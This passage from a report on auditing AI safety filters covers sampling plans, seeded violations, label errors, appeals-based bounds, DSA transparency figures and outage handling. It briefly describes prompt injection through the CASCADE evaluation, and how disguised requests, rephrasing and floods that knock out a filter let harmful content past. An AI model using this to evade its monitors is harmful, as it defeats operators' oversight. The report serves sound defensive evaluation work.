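| A random sample of violations, with variants generated by a declared method | How often a violation has a variant that gets through |

These designs work well when violations are common. In the paper's worked example, software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Auditors check 300 of the discarded sentences and find none relevant, and check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant. With 95% confidence, the software missed at most 853 relevant sentences and its recall is at least 85.3%. On the invented service, where violations are far rarer, 3,000 clean labels and 95 known correct blocks would show only that recall is above 0.9%.

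All the guarantees require the operator to finalize the filter and the audit's rules before anyone sees the labels. Suppose a sample of 3,000 contains two misses and engineers retrain the filter until it blocks both. The new version has no misses in that sample, but the rule of three no longer applies because the engineers used the sample's misses to retrain the filter. Even learning only that a filter failed can influence how engineers build the next version. Engineers may use the labels to improve the filter, but auditors then need a fresh sample to test it.

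Stopping an audit as soon as its estimate reaches a target also biases the result. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, analyse document searches that end the first time estimated recall reaches a target. With a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, their formula gives an expected true recall of about 45%, because a lucky run of finds can end the search early.

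An operator that hasn't chosen a threshold can audit several if it names them in advance. Certifying ten candidates together raises the number of clean labels each one needs for a 1% bound from 299 to 528. If the operator has also fixed its target for misses, it can instead test the candidates in order, from the strictest filter down, and stop at the first failure. This requires no extra labels per candidate, but it certifies only the last one that passed.

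### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses probably cluster just below the blocking threshold, so auditors can label more exchanges there and correct for the imbalance afterwards. They divide the passed exchanges into score bands, called strata, label a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by its share of the traffic. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for estimating recall on online platforms. According to the paper, a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but can't bias it, because people still make the final judgments.

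Sampling evenly across the score range can make recall estimates much more precise when the target is only moderately rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a language model that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of talks with firms. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range gave recall estimates with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. If those are standard deviations for samples of equal size, random sampling would need about six times as many labels to be as precise.

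Importance sampling refines the idea by giving each exchange its own probability of selection and weighting its label by the inverse of that probability. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes stratified sampling as generally less effective than importance sampling. However, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that very few methods address very rare categories with a very small labelling budget, which is the invented operator's situation.

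In the earlier table of thresholds, four of the five daily misses are among the roughly 45,000 passed exchanges that score between 0.3 and 0.5. The fifth is among the 9.95 million that score below 0.3. Labelling all 45,000 would take 2,250 hours and find four of the five misses, far more than random sampling could find in the same time. But the operator doesn't know that the misses are distributed this way. If auditors label 3,000 exchanges that score below 0.3 and find no misses, there could still be up to about 9,900 misses a day in that range. If they find one, its weight adds about 3,300 misses to the estimate.

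Stratifying the sample by filter score improves the estimate of missed content much more than it improves the worst-case bound. The estimate is unbiased whatever scores the misses received, but the advantage of stratifying disappears if those scores were low, as they may be when requests are well disguised.

### Re-judging passed exchanges with a stronger model

A model too slow or costly to screen all traffic can still examine a large sample of what the filter passed. For example, if each exchange cost one cent to judge, the model could judge 3 million for $30,000. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of acceptable exchanges, people would have only about 300 false alarms to read.

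The result then depends on how many violations the stronger model recognises. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to allow for those it overlooks. If the model catches at least a share *s* of every kind of violation, auditors divide the upper bound by *s*. A clean sample of 3 million would bound misses at 10 a day if the model caught every violation. The bound rises to 12.5 if *s* is 80% and to 50 if it is 20%.

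The sensitivity *s* has to hold for every kind of violation, including those that fooled the filter. A stronger model may make the same mistakes as the filter, as layers in a cascade can, and testing the model on known violations won't reveal this. A model with an average sensitivity of 95% can still miss nearly every violation that uses a technique attackers have just started to use. The operator should choose a model with different training from the filter, and treat a clean result as good evidence only about violations that this model can recognise.

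### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those they must hand to the other side. Software selects the documents that look relevant and the lawyers leave the rest unread. An elusion test draws a random sample from the unread pile and counts the relevant documents in it. Lewis and colleagues define elusion as

misses / (misses + correctly passed items),

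which is the share of the discarded pile that someone should have kept.

ACEDS, a professional body, says lawyers often prefer this test when relevant documents are rare, because a random sample of the whole collection would contain too few of them to estimate recall. If elusion is 0.1% among a million unread documents, the search missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If it found 9,000, its recall was about 90%.

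Elusion is almost always tiny for a withheld category. It is 0.00005% with the invented filter on and 0.001% with it off, so both results look excellent. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall even in legal work, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too.

Lawyers have also borrowed sample sizes without checking what the margin of error applies to. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. On the invented service, 2% of passed exchanges is about 200,000 a day. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that people quote such margins as though they applied to recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a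 random sample of 2,399 documents contains about 24 relevant ones. If the search found 18 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 53% to 90%.

### Seeding the traffic with known violations

Auditors can insert known violations and count how many get through, instead of searching for rare misses. This measures recall directly, because every inserted item is something the filter should catch. If the filter misses none of 300 inserted violations, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. The invented filter would probably miss about 15 of the 300, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 8.1% for its miss rate.

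Auditors can convert the miss rate into a number of misses. A filter that correctly blocks *B* exchanges and has a miss rate *r* misses *B* × *r* / (1 − *r*) exchanges. With 95 correct blocks a day, the interval for *r* corresponds to 3 to 8 misses a day. A random sample of 3,000 passed exchanges could only show that there were fewer than 10,000 misses.

This large gain depends on the seeds resembling the violations users actually attempt. The bound from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari requires a random sample of all violations, which nobody has. They warn against using only violations found among the selected items. Seeds copied from last month's blocks would make recall look close to 100%, because the filter has already caught those exchanges.

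Specialists can write new seeds, and testers who found ways past the filter can contribute the examples that worked. Even then, the operator can claim a miss rate under 1% only for violations like those seeded. An attacker's new technique might get past the filter every time without changing the measured rate.

Auditors can make the test harder in a controlled way by adding variants of each seed. They choose a method of paraphrasing or misspelling in advance, apply it to every seed, and count the seeds with at least one variant that gets through. The result covers only that method, so it can't show that the filter catches disguised content in general.

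Where auditors insert the seeds also affects which faults they find. If a software fault lets live traffic bypass the classifier, seeds sent through ordinary-looking accounts will reveal it, but a set of files that engineers run through the classifier won't. When auditors send seeds through these accounts, the operator has to intercept any harmful reply before it leaves the system.

### How a test set distorts a rate

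A test set can contain thousands of items and still give a misleading rate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show this in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* by auditing their own system, CASCADE, one decision at a time. CASCADE looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. It allows each text, refers it to a person, or denies it.

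On 5,000 test texts, CASCADE had a recall of 94.77% and a false positive rate of 11.70%. But 3,281 of those were other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as an imitation of a tool's output. When the researchers kept only the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, recall fell to 85.84% and the false positive rate rose to 21.13%.

The wrappers revealed which texts were malicious. Four of the five contained phrases typical of attacks and held only malicious texts, while the fifth was neutral and held only harmless ones. A rule based only on the wrapper caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false positives. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of the harmless texts on their own but only 3.2% of the same texts in a wrapper, while its detection of malicious texts rose from 86.0% to 98.0%.

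The overall false positive rate is a weighted average, and the test's designer set the weights, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing what share of the harmless texts had wrappers. About half did. If nine in ten had, the same system would have had a false positive rate of about 4.9%.

Copies also make a test set look larger than it is. The 5,000 texts formed at most 1,286 independent groups. Removing exact duplicates barely changed the rates, but ignoring the groups makes the confidence intervals too narrow. If the 300 seeds in the invented audit were ten variants of each of 30 texts, and all variants of a text tended to get the same result, a test with no misses would support a miss rate under about 10%, rather than 1%.

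Some test texts had also served as reference examples for CASCADE. Among malicious texts without wrappers, recall was 92.41% for those it had as references and 83.18% for the others. The comparison doesn't prove that the overlap caused the difference, but testing a filter on its own reference examples is a poor guide to how well it will detect new texts.

The definition of a positive changes the result even more. The rates above count both denials and referrals to a person as positives. When only denials count, the false positive rate was 1.51% and recall was 0.80%, because CASCADE referred 68.5% of the texts to a person. Anyone reporting a filter's error rates therefore needs to specify the mix of test items and which outcomes count as a block.

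### Errors in the audit's own labels

The bounds so far assume that auditors label every exchange correctly. Auditors who overlook violations make the filter look better than it is. Grossman and Cormack report a study of document review in which people found between 25.2% and 79.9% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59.3%. If auditors recognised only 59.3% of violations and found none in a sample of 3,000 passed exchanges, the upper bound would be about 17,000 misses a day instead of 10,000.

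If auditors wrongly label one acceptable exchange in 1,000 as a violation, they will report about 3,000 false violations and one or two real ones in a sample of 3 million exchanges that the filter passed. A second person should therefore check every reported violation.

Among blocked exchanges, labelling errors hide false positives. Suppose auditors are right 85% of the time for both kinds of exchange. They would label about 16.3% of the invented filter's blocks as violations, although only 1.9% are, and would estimate about 4,260 false positives a day instead of 5,000. If they know their own error rates, they can correct the estimate:

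true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

This gives (16.3% − 15%) / (85% − 15%), or 1.9%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the auditors believed that rate was 14%, they would get 3.2%. For rare violations, getting a second opinion on each positive label is safer than relying on this correction.

The reference labels in a published test set can be wrong too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight randomly chosen false positives from CASCADE. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so CASCADE was right to flag it.

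Auditors, like reviewers, may defer to the filter if they see its decision. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that recall estimates are meaningful only when the labels are independent of the process under test.

Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) argue in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* that independent labels on a well-designed random sample can support sound estimates and fair comparisons, even though human judgment is imperfect. Their argument is more reassuring for comparing two filters, where the same labelling errors affect both, than for counting misses that occur once in two million exchanges.

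### Repeating the audit

An operator has to repeat the audit because traffic and models change, but each repetition gives a bad filter another chance to pass by luck. At 95% confidence, an audit clears a filter whose error rate is exactly at the limit about one time in 20. Over 12 monthly audits of such a filter, the chance of at least one false clearance is 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the operator could divide the 5% among the 12 audits, which requires about 83% more clean labels in each. Other statistical methods allow continuous checking, but the operator has to choose one before the labels come in.

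Pooling the samples gives a tighter bound. Twelve clean monthly samples of 3,000 would bound misses at about 830 a day if the filter and its traffic stayed the same all year. That is unlikely, so auditors should record the filter version with every label and pool only comparable periods.

Seeds are better for detecting a change. If auditors send 300 comparable seeds a month and raise an alarm at 23 or more misses, the invented filter, with its 95% recall, would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of months. If recall fell to 90%, the alarm would go off about 93% of the time. Reusing some seeds makes versions of the filter easier to compare, but engineers must not train on them, and auditors have to add new ones as attacks change.

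Auditors should also spread the seeds over time. CASCADE used different thresholds for its first 50 or so requests, so it denied 12 malicious texts near the start of the test but later referred identical copies to a person instead. A short test just after a restart could measure a filter in a state that most users never encounter.

### An audit plan for the invented filter

The following plan would need about three people. It assumes a stronger model that costs one cent per exchange, catches at least 80% of each kind of violation, and wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable exchanges near the threshold and 0.01% elsewhere. All these figures are invented.

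| Material | Sample | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked exchanges | 400 a week | 20 hours a week | False positives a day |
| Blocks of vetted biologists | 300 a month | 15 hours a month | Their false positive rate |
| Passed exchanges scoring 0.3 to 0.5 | All 45,000 a day, through the stronger model | $450 and 5 hours a day | Misses near the threshold |
| Passed exchanges scoring below 0.3 | 100,000 a day at random, through the stronger model | $1,000 and half an hour a day | Misses elsewhere |
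| Seeded violations | 300 a month | 100 specialist hours a month | Recall on known kinds of violation |

Someone who owns neither the limit on false positives nor the limit on misses should run the audit each quarter, as follows:

1. Before sampling, write down the filter version, threshold, sample sizes, alarm levels and what counts as a block.
2. Write at least half the seeds about help that is hard to find elsewhere, because the budget allows only ten such misses a quarter. Count variants of one text as a single seed.
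3. Put the exchanges that people will read into one queue, mixing in some ordinary passed exchanges, and hide all scores and decisions.
4. Have a second auditor judge every apparent miss and a random tenth of the other labels. A specialist settles disagreements.
5. Report the results separately for each score band, kind of violation and filter version, with the number of items behind each rate.
6. Give the labels to the engineers after the quarter's results are final, then draw new samples for the next quarter.

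Engineers should fix a serious miss at once, without waiting for the end of the quarter. The auditors should then start a new count for the changed filter.

The plan measures false positives well, but its evidence about misses is weaker. Over a 90-day quarter, the stronger model would judge 9 million exchanges scoring below 0.3. If people confirm 85% of the violations it flags, the two steps together catch at least 68% of violations. Even if they confirmed no misses in that band during the quarter, there could still be about 440 there, almost the entire budget of 450, and the band near the threshold would add about 360 more. A larger sample would lower the 440, but it couldn't show that this filter is safely within its budget, because its true average is exactly 450 misses a quarter. To pass such an audit reliably, a filter would need to average well under 450.

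## What can appeals, complaints and published figures prove?

A sampling audit takes a lot of labelling, and the labellers share the operator's policy and training. Operators also collect two kinds of record without extra work: appeals from users who object to a block, and reports of content that a filter let through. Agarwal and colleagues show that these records can prove that moderation software missed a declared target, but never that it met one. Their paper is theoretical, with illustrative worked figures and no data from Meta or any other platform.

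### A minimum from successful appeals

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of removals that were wrong, because people who appeal are not typical. Others may not appeal because they know they broke the rules, or because they did nothing wrong but don't know how to object. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* gives Commission figures showing that users appealed 165 million decisions by online platforms in the European Union over two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, about 50 million. The error rate among decisions that nobody appealed could be much higher or lower than 30%.

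Successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, because each one is a removal that the platform itself later judged to be wrong. This minimum holds no matter who chooses to appeal, but it will be far below the true number if few people do.

In the paper's illustration, a platform removes 1,000,000 items and declares an error budget of 3%, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals. Users win 47,000 appeals. At least 4.7% of the removals were therefore wrong, and the platform exceeded its budget, even though nobody has labelled a sample of them.

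Some reversals are not real admissions of error, because staff may restore an item by mistake or out of goodwill. Suppose a share ε of the reversals are of this kind. With *D* removals, *R* reversals and a budget *b*, the platform has still broken its budget if

(1 − ε) × *R* / *D* > *b*.

The finding fails only if ε, the share of granted appeals that are false admissions, is at least 1 − *b* × *D* / *R*, which here is 1 − 30,000 / 47,000, or 36.2%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value with any finding, so that readers can judge whether a share that high is plausible.

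The platform can also run this check every day without producing a false finding, because the count of reversals can only rise. Repeated audits, by contrast, give a bad filter more chances to pass by luck. In the illustration, the count exceeds 30,000 when about 64% of the successful appeals have arrived. If successful appeals eventually totaled 150,000, it would exceed 30,000 after 20% had arrived.

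### A ceiling on recall from confirmed reports

Reports of missed content work in a similar way. If someone reports an item that the software left up, and the platform then removes it under the same rules, the platform has confirmed a miss. Each confirmed miss adds to the violations that the software should have caught, so confirmed misses set an upper limit on recall.

Suppose the same platform confirms 140,000 misses. Even if all 1,000,000 removals were correct, recall could be at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, so the platform can't have met a 95% target. Counting the 47,000 reversed removals as errors lowers this maximum to 87.2%. When nearly all removals are correct, recall falls below 95% once confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals.

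The calculation has to use the largest plausible number of correct removals, not the best estimate. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses only 5 items, all confirmed. Its true recall is 100 / 105, or 95.2%. If an audit underestimated precision at 95%, the calculation would give a "ceiling" of 95 / (95 + 5), or 95%, which is below the true recall.

### Matching the records

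Both bounds depend on conditions that staff can check by inspecting the records:

- Every counted reversal must belong to one of the counted removals. If a platform reverses a December removal in January, the reversal counts towards December.
- Staff must count each reversed decision once, and each missed item once for each type of harm, however many people report it.
- The second reviewer must use the same evidence, policy version and standard as the first decision. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt can't treat every restoration as an admission of error.
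- For the recall ceiling, the removals must include violating content that the platform took down by any route. If another team's removals are missing from the count, the ceiling will be too low.

Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when the appeals check finds a breach. For example, a log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts that engineers restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. This would also be a defect, because the platform would be publishing a precision figure without knowing which removals it covers.

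Finding no breach is very weak evidence of quality. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, reversals could never exceed a 3% budget, however bad the software was. Agarwal and colleagues would report such a case as "uninformative" rather than clean, under a rule the platform sets before looking at the data. A platform can also avoid breaches by granting fewer appeals. And if reviewers misread the policy the same way the software does, they will uphold its mistakes. There is some evidence that platforms uphold decisions they shouldn't. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies that hear disputes under EU law reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed, though people choose which cases to bring.

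### Why comparing appeals with an audit fails

A platform that has declared no target might instead compare its number of reversals with an audit, which samples removals and gives an upper confidence bound on the number that were wrong. If reversals exceed that bound, something seems to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues built this check first and found that it doesn't test the quality of moderation.

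The true number of wrongful removals is at least the number of reversals. If reversals exceed the audit's upper bound, the true number must exceed it too, so the bound was wrong. A valid 95% bound is wrong at most 5% of the time, so reversals will exceed it at most 5% of the time, however good or bad the software is.

Suppose wrongful removals rise from 20,000 to 100,000 per million and half of them are reversed on appeal, so reversals rise from 10,000 to 50,000. A sound audit's upper bound on wrongful removals might rise from 25,000 to 110,000, and reversals would stay below it throughout. But 50,000 reversals would exceed a fixed budget of 30,000 and immediately prove a breach.

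If the alarm goes off, most likely either the audit's sample was unrepresentative or the two sets of records cover different removals. These measurement faults are worth investigating, but they are not evidence about the filter.

### From removed posts to blocked replies

These bounds carry over poorly to AI assistants, mainly because users behave differently. People whose posts disappear may want them back, but someone whose request triggers a filter can rephrase it in seconds or may already have an answer from a fallback model. If the operator secretly weakens answers, as Anthropic first did for some requests to Fable 5, the user doesn't know there is anything to appeal. The operator can't count a successful rephrasing as an admitted error, because nobody has reviewed the case and attackers also rephrase their requests.

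The invented filter has a limit of 5,000 false positives a day. Suppose it actually produces 10,000. Appeals would prove the breach only if users successfully appealed more than half of them. If users successfully appealed only one in 100, the filter would have to block more than 500,000 acceptable exchanges a day before appeals proved a breach.

Appeals could work better for small groups with high error rates. The invented budget allows the filter to block 2% of the vetted biologists' acceptable exchanges, or 6,000 in a 30-day month. If it blocked 20%, or 60,000, successful appeals against just over one in ten of those blocks would prove the breach. Researchers who depend on the service might well appeal that often if an appeal took one click.

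But appeals from researchers often break the rule that the reviewer and the filter should judge the same evidence. A virologist who explains where she works gives the reviewer information that the filter didn't have. The reviewer may be right to release the answer even if the filter applied the policy correctly to the information it had. For dual-use subjects, the share of reversals that don't indicate a filter error could easily exceed a break-even value of 36.2%.

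The method works better for account closures, because a user who loses an account has a strong reason to appeal. OpenAI stated in its transparency report for 2024 that it generally lets users appeal when it terminates their accounts, and that a person reviews the appeal.

Misses are harder to learn about, because a user who wanted withheld content and got it has no reason to tell anyone. Reports have to come from someone else, such as the Amazon researchers who found the gap in Fable 5's filter. A person who appears in a sexualised image has good reason to report it if they ever see it, but the only person who sees instructions for a biological weapon may be the one who asked for them.

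The operator also has to act on the reports it gets. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form. CCDH, which campaigns on the issue, says almost all of the reports went unanswered. The test was small, but it points to a weakness in the method. A report becomes a confirmed miss only if somebody at the company reviews it, so a company that ignored every report would have a recall ceiling of 100%.

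The ceiling is also very loose for rare categories. Suppose someone reported all five of the invented filter's daily misses. If the operator assumed that all 5,095 blocks were correct, the ceiling would be 5,095 / 5,100, or 99.9%. The earlier sample of 400 blocks put the number of correct blocks at no more than about 200, which lowers the ceiling to 97.6%, still above the true recall of 95%. A limit on the number of misses avoids this problem. The invented budget allows ten serious misses a quarter, so an eleventh confirmed serious miss proves a breach without a recall calculation.

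### What the Digital Services Act requires

The appeals check depends on figures that platforms don't always publish. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, requires them to publish some. Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires providers to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, and to describe their use of automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

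Under Article 42 of the DSA, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. Services of that size must also pay for an independent audit every year, which KPMG describes as an assessment of their compliance with the DSA. In 2024 the European Commission adopted a common reporting template that includes accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to calculate them. The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025.

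The template covers the right quantities but leaves open how to measure them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* objects that the law doesn't specify which data to use or what counts as a correct decision, and adds that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare. The template also includes recall "for automatically removed content", which nobody can calculate from removed content alone because recall depends on what the software failed to remove.

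Agarwal and colleagues find three ways of reporting accuracy that the text seems to permit. A provider can re-examine a random sample of its decisions, which costs money but gives a figure that appeals can test. It can describe its accuracy without giving a number, which leaves no figure to test. Or it can define accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned on appeal, which appeals could never contradict because the figure is calculated from them. Under this definition, the platform in the illustration would report an accuracy of 95.3%. If its staff granted half as many appeals, that figure would rise to about 97.7%, even with no fewer wrongful removals.

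More fundamentally, the DSA doesn't require providers to declare a target in advance, so a provider can report a very bad figure without breaking a promise. Agarwal and colleagues would fix this by requiring providers to publish an error budget for each stream of decisions. They acknowledge that separate targets for every policy, market and language would be a heavy burden, and that small markets have too few decisions for sampling to work. They work for one of the companies that would have to comply.

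### What platforms have reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format from eight large social media platforms. All eight platforms' reports had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. The table gives some of the figures the platforms reported for their automated moderation.

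| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for user content show how little we can learn from accuracy. If all three figures describe the same material, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. A recall of 0.15% would mean the software missed 998 of every 1,000 violations. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, and Trujillo and colleagues cite the gap between user content and advertisements as a reason to doubt that the figures are comparable. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though, by its own figures, its software missed nearly half the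 violations.

TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its report for the second half gives 91.8%. A change of definition seems more likely than a tenfold rise in errors within months, though the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's disclosures by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, found that platforms use labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that are not equivalent. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics.

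The DSA also makes platforms send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The totals there should match the totals in the reports, but Trujillo and colleagues found that they often differ enormously:

| Platform and type of action, second half of 2025 | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, own-initiative actions on user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
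| LinkedIn, own-initiative actions | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat, actions after notices of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| Pinterest, own-initiative actions | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |

Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, although the decisions came almost instantly. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether the platforms' reports or the database records are right, or find decisions that a platform left out of both. Different ways of counting may explain some of the differences.

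These mismatches matter for the appeals check because its first condition is that every reversal must belong to a known set of decisions. Dividing YouTube's reversals by the number of records in the database gives a rate over 170 times as high as dividing them by the count in its report. For several of these platforms, two official counts from the same company can't yet be compared, although the European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms.

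Some analysts use appeals to look for changes in quality. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines whether a spike in Meta's enforcement meant that Meta had begun to remove innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, so the article also looks at how many succeeded. This second check is necessary because wrongful removals can rise without an increase in appeals if the people newly affected are less likely to appeal.

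### Which AI assistants the rules reach

The DSA already applies to parts of some AI assistants. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes this as the first such designation for an AI chatbot. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the additional duties apply by January 2027, so no yearly DSA audit of ChatGPT was due in 2026. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* notes that ChatGPT was already subject to the general duties, which include the Article 15 report.

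It is less clear whether any of this covers the filter on a chatbot's replies. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it combines chat with web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment that OpenAI must carry out. They add that it is not yet known whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The duty to report accuracy by language may not apply, because it covers very large platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

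The reports so far suggest that AI companies read the duty narrowly. OpenAI's report for 2024 lists measures against content, such as closing accounts, disabling shared links and blocking search results, but doesn't list withholding a reply from the user who asked for it. Under the heading of accuracy and error, OpenAI reports a 42% improvement in a measure that combines precision and recall on its internal test of a moderation model, consistent across 98% of the languages tested. That could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.6 to 0.85, so a reader can't work out an error rate from it. OpenAI's cover letter for 2025 gives no accuracy figure.

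Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai service and calls the template "not always suitable" for such a service. The overview describes classifiers that check for policy violations during a conversation, but doesn't give their error rates. Like OpenAI, Anthropic publishes its detailed figures in separate files.

An auditor could check whether these companies have published what the DSA requires, but could not conclude that a filter had exceeded its error budget, because the DSA doesn't require the companies to have one.

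### Outside audits in the United States

American proposals for outside checks focus on who should examine AI developers. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside audits but is voluntary, so it can't compel any company to publish a filter's error rates. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment could make it easier to hold a careless auditor to account, but it wouldn't determine what an auditor measures or what the public sees.

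Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside checks on developers. Whether such a law produces usable figures about filters depends on the specific duties it imposes. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without measuring any error rates, or can measure them and not publish the results.

For outsiders to test a filter with the methods of Agarwal and colleagues, a developer would have to publish its error limits before the test period began, along with the exact traffic and filter version they covered. Afterwards, it would have to publish how many blocks there were, how many users could appeal, how many it reversed on the original evidence, and how many misses it confirmed. It would also need to explain whether each accuracy figure came from a sample, from appeals or from staff opinion. A company with an appeals process should already have most of these counts, but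 it would have to commit to the limits before knowing whether it could meet them.

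## What should happen when the filter fails or the budget is spent?

An operator needs to plan for three events. The filter may stop running, leaving traffic unscreened. It may keep running but let through an exchange that could do serious harm. Or its errors may exceed the budget, even if no single error is an emergency. Each event needs its own response, since restarting the software won't close a bypass and retraining a classifier takes too long to help during an outage.

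### When the filter stops running

When the filter is down, the service can block every reply (failing closed), allow every reply (failing open), or send every request to a less capable model. If nobody chooses in advance, the outcome depends on the default a programmer wrote for when the filter doesn't respond.

The table compares the options for a one-hour outage of the invented filter, when about 417,000 exchanges arrive.

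| Response | Result after one hour | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything | About 417,000 acceptable exchanges get no answer | A single miss could be catastrophic and no safe substitute is ready |
| Allow everything | About 4 violations get through | A single miss does little harm and users need the service urgently |
| Use a weaker model | About 417,000 acceptable exchanges get a weaker answer | The weaker model can't give dangerous help and has enough spare capacity |

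Blocking everything for an hour produces as many false positives as the working filter makes in 83 days. In an ordinary hour, it blocks about 100,000 acceptable exchanges for every violation it stops, so an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives would leave the service open.

Attempts may rise during an outage, because attackers who notice it will hurry to exploit it, and some may cause one by flooding the filter with requests. If attempts rose a hundredfold, about 417 violations would get through in an hour, nearly all of the 450 misses allowed for the quarter. Blocking would then stop one violation for every 1,000 acceptable exchanges, and the same operator should close the service. For content as dangerous as help with biological weapons, the operator should assume that attackers will notice an outage.

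Sending everyone to a weaker model avoids most of this dilemma. In the invented budget, a false positive counts a fifth as much when the user still gets an answer. But the weaker model normally handles only the 5,095 exchanges a day that the filter flags, and in an outage it would have to handle nearly 2,000 times as many. It also needs safeguards that don't depend on the broken filter. Anthropic says its fallback models have their own safety systems, which can block a request a second time.

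If only part of a cascade fails, the operator can keep using the rest. If the second stage of the hypothetical cascade fails, the first stage still escalates 98% of violations and only 5% of acceptable exchanges, so the operator could send just those exchanges, about 21,000 an hour, to the weaker model. If the first stage fails instead, the second can screen everything only if it can handle 20 times its usual traffic.

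Some failures produce no error message. For example, a faulty update might make the filter pass everything while appearing to work. The invented filter flags about 3.5 exchanges a minute. If flags arrived at random at a steady rate, a five-minute period with no flags would occur by chance about once in 50 million. Real traffic varies during the day, so engineers should compare the flag rate with the usual rate for that hour. They can also send a known violation every minute and check that the filter blocks it.

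Businesses that build on someone else's model can't make these choices themselves. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers depend on its safeguards but don't operate them. A hospital or bank would need to know before an outage whether its requests will fail, go to a weaker model or pass unchecked.

### Checking exchanges after the fact

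If the service stayed open during the outage and stored the traffic, the operator can run the filter on that traffic afterwards. For the one-hour outage, the filter would flag about four violations and 210 acceptable exchanges, few enough for people to read in a day.

Delayed monitoring can also find misses when the filter is working. A live filter has to decide within seconds, but a later check can use a larger model and compare many exchanges from one account. Anthropic has used delayed monitoring since at least May 2025, when it described backing its live classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for bypass attempts.

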